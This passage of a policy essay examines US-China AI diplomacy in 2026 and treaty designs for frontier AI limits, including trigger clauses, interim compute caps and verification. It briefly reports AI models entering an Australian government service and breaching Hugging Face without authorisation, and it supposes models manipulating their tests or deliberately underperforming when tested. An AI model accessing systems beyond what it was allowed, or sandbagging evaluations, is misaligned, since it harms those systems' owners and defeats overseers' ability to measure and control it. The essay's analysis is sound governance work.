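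Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

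An accident from June 2026 shows why those criteria matter. During an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Information Age reported in November that Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September. If the service had been Chinese, nobody outside the two governments could tell whether the September arrangement would have required the United States to send an alert, and a government that stayed silent could say that it had broken no promise. The nuclear notification convention adopted after Chernobyl gives governments less room to stay silent.

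### What November produced

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American preparations, set out his hopes for the next round. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed these topics. By 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange.

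The leaders themselves announced the public results of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that both thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he opposed strong regulation of AI and said he would not allow it. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by China's state news agency.

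The next day Bessent announced a firmer agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both sides agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. If that is accurate, a voluntary promise about an outcome followed the dialogue within two months, faster than any escalation in the historical cases.

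The pledge deserves less weight for several reasons. Part of it is old, since it extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The words "major" and "involved" are very vague, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. It also covers how armies use AI, not what companies build, so both countries could keep it while frontier development carried on as before. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why the two countries were able to reach it.

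On 16 November, that same week, the United States unilaterally announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. For now, it uses binding limits to stay ahead of China, while its talks with China are mostly about procedure.

Even so, the two governments have made progress since 2023. One meeting in Geneva has become a dialogue with repeated sessions and a promised incident channel, and in eight weeks Trump went from wanting to leave AI exactly where it was to accepting undefined guardrails. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has suggested cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That may be realistic, but it would still be an early procedural step, three years after Biden and Xi first agreed to talk. Trump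 and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Companies that now ask for limits

Supporters of starting with procedure can point to a change in the AI industry during 2026. In June, Dario Amodei, whose company had backed transparency rules as a first step, concluded that they were no longer enough. In September he called for a slowdown, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported.

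In November Amodei proposed legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Much of it is procedural: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. But two proposals are limits. The government could block a risky training run, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would directly restrain the feedback loop behind a short takeoff, though only briefly each time. Amodei still opposes a general pause. On 30 November OpenAI also called for shared limits.

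It is harder to say whether procedure caused this change. Amodei's main evidence was the hacking ability of Anthropic's model, which the company would have discovered whatever the law was. The employees' letter on pacing AI research appeared on 28 July. Five days earlier, participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe were discussing how unreleased OpenAI models had breached the company Hugging Face. Organisers presumably started collecting signatures before then, so the breach may have helped the letter's reception more than it inspired the text. Still, the timing fits incidents and capability gains better than anything diplomats did in Geneva or Delhi.

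The American government's conduct supports the same conclusion. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily give officials up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Although it had just disclaimed the power to stop a model, the government then put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, without a treaty or a new statute. By July, the hold had led foreign governments to ask for reassurance about access to American models.

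Procedures did contribute something. The American institute set up around the time of the Bletchley summit, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with five leading developers to test their models before release, three of them signed in May 2026. Officials can hardly decide to hold back a model that nobody in government has examined. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the June order's access scheme will connect to this testing at all. The talks and institutes of the past three years also gave legislators a shared vocabulary of frontier models, thresholds and serious incidents. Probably, accidents and stronger models created the demand for limits, and earlier procedural work made it somewhat easier to say what the limits should be.

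The companies' change of mind also fits poorly with the critics' claim that firms that comply with weak rules become defenders of those rules. If that were so, Anthropic and OpenAI should have been defending disclosure in 2026, but they were asking for more. They may have other motives. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect the leading firms from competitors. But a limit can be worth having even if some firms gain from it.

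### Rules that became weaker

Governments have also moved backwards, sometimes quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations. This was a binding procedural duty, but Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The 2026 order partly replaced it with a voluntary scheme. A White House accord of September 2026 was "morally binding", which implies that it has no legal force. The accord drew criticism from Brookings, where Tom Wheeler had urged the G7 in July to make AI standards enforceable.

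Even the EU, which has the most demanding law on AI, has delayed part of it. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU deferred them to December 2027 while letting the Act's lighter transparency rules take effect on schedule. The delay supports the critics less than it seems to, because many of the deferred duties are themselves procedural, such as risk management and documentation. The Act's outright bans on a few practices, including social scoring, were in the law from the start and have applied since February 2025.

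The clearest example of a ceiling comes from a confidential US bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Some federal laws set a minimum and let states go further, while others forbid states to impose anything stricter. A weak federal law of the second kind would be a ceiling, because California could no longer tighten its own law after an accident.

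Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, so the final effect is unknown. The episode still adds to the critics' case, because domestic legislators who implement a treaty could enact its minimum as the only rule that applies, which would remove the freedom to exceed it. Both sides of the argument can quote Anthropic, which was asking in public for stronger powers and in private for a bill that safety advocates considered weaker than the main one before Congress.

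### How much three years can show

None of these talks has produced a binding international limit on frontier AI, which is close to what either side would have predicted. Even the ozone agreements, the fastest of the historical treaties that began with a framework, took four years to put specific duties into force, and most of these treaties took more than ten.

A rough calculation shows how little the absence of a limit should change anyone's mind. Suppose that if supporters are right about escalation, there was a 90 percent chance of seeing no binding limit within three years, and that if critics are right the chance was 99 percent. Someone who began undecided, at 50 percent for each view, should now give the supporters' view

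0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 48 percent.

The direction of the individual steps is more informative, and it is mixed. Seoul went beyond Bletchley, the G7 added reporting to its code, and the United States and China turned occasional contact into a dialogue. But Paris fell short of Seoul, and the G7 leaders left the reporting framework out of their texts. The steps are also not independent. The change of American president in January 2025 led to both the weaker summit in Paris and the end of compulsory reporting in the United States, so counting them as two separate failures of procedure would exaggerate the evidence.

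The American testing institute survived the change of president under a new name, but the requirement to report large training runs ended. A treaty would have been harder to abandon than a presidential order or a summit declaration, though Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. For critics who care mainly about timing, it hardly matters whether procedure would have produced limits eventually, because three of the years available for negotiating them have passed and the governments concerned have yet to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

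By the end of 2027 the record will be four years old, and several deadlines will have passed.

| | Would favour beginning with procedure | Would favour the critics |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese incident channel | The two governments agree criteria for alerts and use the channel in a real incident | There are still no criteria, or one side stays silent about a serious accident |
| "Minimum guardrails" | A written text names something that both countries will prevent their developers from doing | Leaders repeat the phrase at further summits |
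| UN Global Dialogue | The General Assembly extends it and lets it prepare a negotiation | It lapses after May 2027, or continues only as a place to exchange views |
| EU high-risk duties | They apply in December 2027 | The EU postpones them again |
| National laws | Governments adopt limits and rely on shared tests or reports to set them | Weak national rules forbid stricter local ones |

The first two rows matter most because a cap needs both countries. A written guardrail would be strong evidence even if it covered only a narrow danger, such as the release of models that can carry out major cyberattacks on their own. Alert criteria alone would be weaker evidence because they would improve the procedure without limiting anything.

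A serious accident could make it hard to tell whether the talks had led to a limit. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit a month after an accident, critics would credit the accident and supporters would credit the talks. The way the agreement was drafted might settle the question. If negotiators used definitions, tests and contacts from the talks, that would show that procedure had saved time. If officials drafted the text from scratch in those weeks, that would suggest that the talks had added little.

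## Agreements that write later limits into the first text

A treaty on reporting and testing can also provide for later limits. Its drafters can set a date for negotiating them, let members tighten them by vote, or define an event that brings them into effect. These terms are meant to save some of the years that the move from procedure to binding limits usually takes, while keeping the main attraction of beginning with procedure, which is that reluctant governments might sign soon. Other designs start instead with a temporary cap, the means of verification or a small group of strict members.

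### Dates for the next treaty

Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention in which states would accept detailed duties wherever they already agree and general duties elsewhere. The text would also list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. Most framework conventions leave the subjects of later protocols open, so governments can spend years deciding what to discuss. If states could not agree on full verification, the convention could at least create a basic verification system, which the conference of the parties could develop further without a protocol. Members could also make access to their markets, or to some of AI's benefits, depend on compliance.

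The dated list addresses the critics' premise that escalation takes years, and the detailed duties make it less likely that states will go no further than the first text. But a state can keep a promise to negotiate without agreeing to anything. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the five nuclear powers it recognises still have their weapons.

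Deadlines have a mixed record. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985, they asked for a conference on a CFC protocol in 1987 if possible, and they held it that year. In 1995, climate negotiators set a 1997 deadline, which they met in Kyoto. But they missed their 2009 deadline in Copenhagen, and negotiators in the UN talks on plastic pollution missed theirs at the end of 2024. A deadline probably helps governments that already want a result more than it moves those that don't. It also does nothing to speed up ratification, which took far longer than the negotiations for Kyoto.

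The detailed duties depend on how much states agree on. Villalobos and Maas saw that governments and experts increasingly thought some systems should be off limits. They suggested bans on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, might pursue aims their developers did not intend, or are very easy to misuse. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out hours of work, so a ban on long-range planning could cover existing products. If states agree only on reporting and testing, the hybrid contains no limits and is no different from an agreement that begins with procedure.

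Drafters could strengthen a deadline by attaching a default. For example, the first text could contain a cap that takes effect on 1 January 2029 unless members have agreed on a different one. A state that disliked the cap would then have a reason to negotiate instead of delaying. However, it would have to accept the default cap when it signed.

### Tightening a limit by vote

Members of a treaty can also agree in advance that some changes need no ratification. Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets members change the size and timing of cuts in chemicals that the protocol already controls. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If members try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries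 voting and a majority of the others. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

Governments adopted the first *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) on 29 June 1990, and the new rules took effect just over eight months later, on 7 March 1991. Governments adjusted the controls at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The adjustments replaced the original requirement to halve CFC use with a requirement that industrial countries end it by 1996, except for a few essential uses. Members made these decisions by consensus, so the possibility of a vote has served mainly as a threat.

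Adding a new chemical takes much longer, because it requires an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. For example, members discussed HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced many of the banned chemicals, for six years and negotiated for another year before adopting the Kigali Amendment in 2016 (Birmpili 2018, *Montreal Protocol at 30*). The amendment entered into force in 2019.

An AI treaty could use adjustments to lower a compute cap as training became more efficient. Members could adjust only the limits already in the text, so drafters would have to list every quantity they might later want to limit, such as training compute, chips per site or the use of AI in AI research. A purely procedural treaty would contain no limits to adjust. Drafters might get round this by including a cap so high that no developer would reach it for a year or two, but a government opposed to limits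 would understand that the cap was meant to be lowered later.

Voting rules would also be a problem. Under the original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, a majority had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. If an AI treaty counted computing power in the same way, China would be unlikely to join, because the United States has enough computing power to block any change and China does not. If every majority had to include both countries, adjusting the limits by vote would still avoid the delay of ratification, but either country could veto any adjustment.

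National law can also block later limits. In 1990 the US Congress wrote the ozone protocol into domestic law and defined it to include later adjustments, so these need no new American ratification. But after members agreed in 1997 to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide, Congress tied the American phase-out to the schedule in force on 21 October 1998 and barred regulators from setting a stricter one.

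Members could still exempt critical uses of methyl bromide, and their decisions attached conditions to these exemptions. An environmental group sued the American government for allowing more of the pesticide than those conditions permitted. The D.C. Circuit held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) that such decisions, unlike adjustments, were not law that American courts could enforce. The judges warned that enforcing them might let an international body make American law without the Senate's consent. The decisions may still bind the United States internationally. An AI treaty that relied on votes would need Congress to accept future adjustments in advance, and a later Congress could withdraw that acceptance.

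### Triggers agreed in advance

With a trigger clause, states negotiate and ratify the limit at the start and leave only its starting date open, so the years spent reaching a binding limit come before the warning. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed such an agreement in TIME in 2024. Under it, the United States, China and other members would halt potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to escaping human control.

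A fuller version comes from Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It would work as follows:

1. Public AI safety institutes set a threshold of training compute and revise it over time.
2. The institutes test every model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Other auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
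3. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the state concerned must make sure that development pauses.
4. Governments check compliance through reports of chip sales, cloud companies' records of how much computing their customers use, satellite images and inspections.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, would set the trigger earlier. Wagman proposes agreeing on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research unaided, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual rise in a developer's use of computing power. When these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards, specified development steps would slow or stop before anyone reached that ability. Noema's *AI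 Safety Is A Global Public Good* also calls for early-warning thresholds below the red lines that developers must not cross.

An early trigger would address two of the critics' premises, that AI may become dangerous before governments act and that late limits fail. But it requires a measurement that governments will accept even when doing so is against their interests. Scholefield and colleagues concede that the science of testing models is immature. A small change in how testers phrase a question can alter the result, and no set of tests can cover every way a model might cause harm.

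They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to a model could make such a weapon. This would take longer than a quiz, so drafters may have to choose between triggering limits quickly and basing them on evidence that people accept.

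Scholefield and colleagues leave the burden of proof unclear. Under their treaty, the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but a developer must pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. When the evidence is inconclusive, only the first wording would stop the developer.

Drafters can decide in advance which side benefits from a deadlock. When the UN Security Council agreed to lift sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it provided that they would return 30 days after a party reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally of Iran could block their return with a veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China called the step invalid. An AI agreement could similarly provide that a pause begins unless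 members vote to stop it. But unlike Iran, which had no vote in the Council, the states subject to an AI pause would have to agree to the clause themselves.

### A cap that expires

Some governments might accept an immediate limit if it had an end date. An interim cap could hold training runs to their present size for two years and lapse unless members renewed it. This would reduce the danger of limits coming too late, because the cap would apply while diplomats negotiated longer-lasting rules. SALT I was a five-year interim agreement of this kind. When it expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union said they would keep observing it, but the fuller treaty they signed in 1979 never entered into force.

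Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, rates a fixed period highly for precedent and ease of verification, and suggests it as a stopgap while states work out something more precise. But developers who expect the cap to lapse can use the time to prepare larger runs, and opponents of the cap can concentrate their lobbying on the renewal date. If, for example, the number of chips available to a leading developer doubled each year, the developer could quadruple the size of its largest run as soon as a two-year cap ended. Raising the cap gradually would spread that increase over time.

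If renewing an interim cap requires consensus, a single unwilling state can end the cap by withholding its agreement, even though consensus protects the ban in the MIRI draft. An interim cap is also harder for governments to accept than a procedural treaty, because it imposes a real limit immediately, though the end date makes that limit easier to accept.

### Verification before any limit

Governments commit themselves to much less if they first build the means to check a limit and decide later whether to have one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of what the owner of a data centre might need to prove:

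- its chips are only running models, not training them
- the model in use is a particular one that has passed certain tests
- a training run follows agreed code and data

Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system that re-runs computations to check them, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in governments buying such tools, so the published test results will be better evidence than Amodo's own optimism.

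Working verification tools would let a limit take effect sooner and might keep late limits feasible for longer. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but American doubts about how well Soviet explosions could be measured helped delay ratification for 16 years. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

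Those scientists knew which number they had to measure because governments had already agreed on the limit, but AI engineers have no such target. Amodo notes that some tools can verify only one kind of claim, and it asks companies and governments which claims matter most. Without an answer, engineers might spend years on equipment for checking training runs and then find that governments want to limit automated research.

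A government that does not want a limit can also delay it by repeatedly asking for better verification. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and would settle for making cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. MIRI's researchers object to the delay itself. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise against merely keeping a later shutdown possible.

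### A small strict group

States could instead begin with strict terms among a few members and admit others later. This approach did better in Downs's comparison, and the MIRI draft follows it. It keeps a weak first text from limiting how strict later terms can be, and states don't have to wait for a large conference. For AI, however, it helps only once the United States and China have both agreed to join.

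Trade rules could then give other countries a reason to join. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify whether countries meet common AI standards. To keep their own certificates, members would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

Latecomers may resent rules they did not help to write. The Council of Europe opened a convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001. According to Villalobos and Maas, Brazil stayed out until 2022 and India had still not signed when their paper was written, partly because neither country had taken part in the negotiations. An AI group could offer new members a say in revising the rules, but then each accession would reopen the strict terms that justified starting with a small group.

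### When limits should end

A government may accept a limit more readily if it knows how the limit can end. Finke surveyed eight arms control and environmental regimes and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of the regimes' exit terms cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

A good condition for relaxing a cap would show accurately whether the danger had fallen, and rival governments would be able to verify it, but these aims conflict. Anyone can check whether a fixed period has ended, but its ending is not evidence of safety. A period without serious accidents is also fairly easy to verify, but it is weak evidence about more powerful systems not yet built. Someone who wanted the cap to continue could also cause an accident deliberately.

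Progress in safety research would be a more accurate guide, but researchers have not agreed on how much is enough. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to public challenge, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have acted too early.

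Finke's own proposal would impose a compute cap immediately and leave the conditions for relaxing it until later, whereas the Vienna Convention on ozone left the limits themselves until later. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. The text would also need a rule for what happens if members cannot agree on whether to extend or end it. If the cap lapsed by default, any state that wanted to be free of it would have a reason to reject every proposed condition.

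Members could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a large frontier data centre has taken about four months, so members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Notice periods in the treaties surveyed range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. A short period makes joining less risky for each state, but it also means the other members can rely less on the cap.

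Drafters can also allow for an outsider's progress without letting members leave the treaty. A 1936 naval treaty between the United States, Britain and France let its members exceed its limits if other countries did. In 1938 they used this clause to permit larger battleships, after Japan refused to disclose what it was building. An AI treaty could similarly raise its cap by a set amount if a non-member exceeded it, while keeping its inspections in place.

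### A thirty-day trigger in practice

An imaginary treaty shows how these clauses would work together. All of its numbers are illustrative. The United States, China and several other countries agree that:

- national institutes will run every frontier model on a shared, secret test of 200 AI research tasks and report the scores within 15 days of the end of each quarter
- the threshold is 60 percent of tasks completed without human help
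- thirty days after a report that a model has crossed the threshold, all members will halt training runs above 10^26 operations for 180 days
- if a member disputes the score, a joint panel will repeat the test, and the pause will begin on schedule unless the panel shows that the model is below the threshold
- any member may withdraw with four months' notice

#### The crossing

An American company's best model scores 48 percent in the first quarter and 57 percent in the second. On 10 July, a new model scores 63 percent. The next report is not due until 15 October, so the pause would start on 14 November, 127 days after the new model crossed the threshold. At the faster rate that the UN's scientific panel cites, the length of tasks AI can do would double in that time.

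Most of this delay comes from the reporting schedule. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that New York's RAISE Act requires notice of serious incidents within about 72 hours. If the treaty applied the same deadline to crossings, the pause would begin on 12 August. The company might still use the thirty days to rush through a large run. To prevent that, the drafters could forbid new runs from the day of the report and reserve the thirty days for stopping existing ones safely.

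#### The disputed measurement

Suppose the treaty has the 72-hour rule and the company says that the high score was luck. With only 200 tasks, it has a point. If success on each task is independent, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 200) = 0.067,

or about 7 percentage points either way. The panel runs another 200 tasks, and the model completes 58 percent. The combined score is 60.5 percent with a margin of about 5 points, so nobody can show on which side of the threshold the model really falls.

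The burden of proof therefore decides whether there is a pause.

| Rule | Score on 200 tasks that would start a pause |
|---|---|
| Pause only if the model is clearly above 60 percent | About 67 percent or more |
| Pause unless the model is clearly below 60 percent | About 53 percent or more |

At the earlier pace of nine points a quarter, a model would take four to five months to go from 53 to 67 percent, so the choice of rule could matter more than the thirty-day notice period. This treaty puts the burden of proof on those who oppose the pause, so the pause begins on 12 August. A test with 2,000 tasks would cut the margin of error to about 2 points. The larger test would not help if the model deliberately performed worse when it recognised a test, or if governments disagreed about whether the tasks measured danger.

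#### The refusal

The American government now declares the test flawed and lets the company continue. Inspectors confirm within two weeks that training has not stopped. China can keep to the pause and fall behind, or resume its own large runs, which would end the pause. It can also retaliate, for instance by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. If China had refused instead, the United States and its allies could have cut off its supply of advanced chips, a stronger threat than any China could make.

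Open refusal is easy to see, so a penalty deters it if the penalty costs more than the government gains by continuing. Against secret cheating, the condition is

chance of detection × cost of the penalty > gain from cheating.

If a six-month lead is worth 100 units and inspectors detect 80 percent of violations, the penalty must exceed 125 units to deter a violation, or 250 if they detect only 40 percent. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power may value the lead above any penalty that other states could impose.

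Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that governments and companies also agree publicly that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence that knew of this agreement might refuse to reward its makers for cheating. The idea needs no inspectors, but it works only if the cheater's system has dependable values, and a pause would be most needed when nobody knew how to build such a system.

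The United States could also have left the treaty lawfully. If officials had seen the scores rising and given notice on 1 June, the withdrawal would have taken effect on 1 October, and the 180-day pause would have bound the country for only 50 days. An AI treaty could prevent this by suspending withdrawals during a pause. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule, under which a member involved in an armed conflict cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends, but no state with nuclear weapons has signed that treaty.

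### Whether states would accept an automatic limit

Critics can reply that a government that rejects limits now will also reject limits that take effect automatically later, since it can foresee their effect. Chatham House (2026) considers binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI governance close to impossible at present, and thinks progress may come only when the consequences of inaction become too serious. Brookings recommends that American and Chinese officials leave red lines and restrictions on releases until gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. Including a trigger in the first text would reverse that order and might prevent the early agreement that supporters wanted. Governments might also accept the clause only with a threshold so high, or wording so vague, that it would never take effect.

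Defenders answer that a government expects to lose less from a conditional promise than from an immediate limit. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units from a pause and sees a 20 percent chance that the trigger will take effect while it is a member. Its expected loss is 20 if it signs a treaty with the trigger and 100 if it accepts an immediate pause. Governments also don't need to agree about the danger. A sceptical government expects to lose little by signing because it thinks the trigger will probably never take effect, while a worried government values the same promise highly because it thinks the trigger probably will.

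This bargain gets harder to strike as AI advances. Once both governments expect AI to cross the threshold within months, they give up almost as much by making the conditional promise as by accepting an immediate limit. A trigger is therefore easiest to agree on while the danger still seems remote, which is a reason to include it in an early treaty rather than a later protocol. Sceptical governments may still worry about false alarms, or about giving foreign officials a say in when their companies must stop.

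A government may also find a promise easy to make because it does not expect to keep it. OpenAI loosened its own safety framework within a year of the Seoul summit, but a treaty would be harder to revise than a company policy, especially if legislatures had already written the pause into national law.

The trigger clause would also force a reluctant government to break its word publicly if it wanted to avoid a limit, after its own testing institute had reported that the threshold had been crossed. Under a purely procedural treaty, it could prevent the limit by withholding its consent. The clause would probably not stop a government determined to win a race, but it might stop one that was divided over whether to continue.

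Before negotiating a full treaty, the United States and China could find out how far apart they are by trying to write the definition of a "genuine security threat" that the Center for American Progress proposed. If they agreed on a definition inspectors could measure, they would have settled one of the hardest parts of a trigger clause. If they agreed only on a general phrase, any automatic limit based on it would probably break down at the first disputed measurement.
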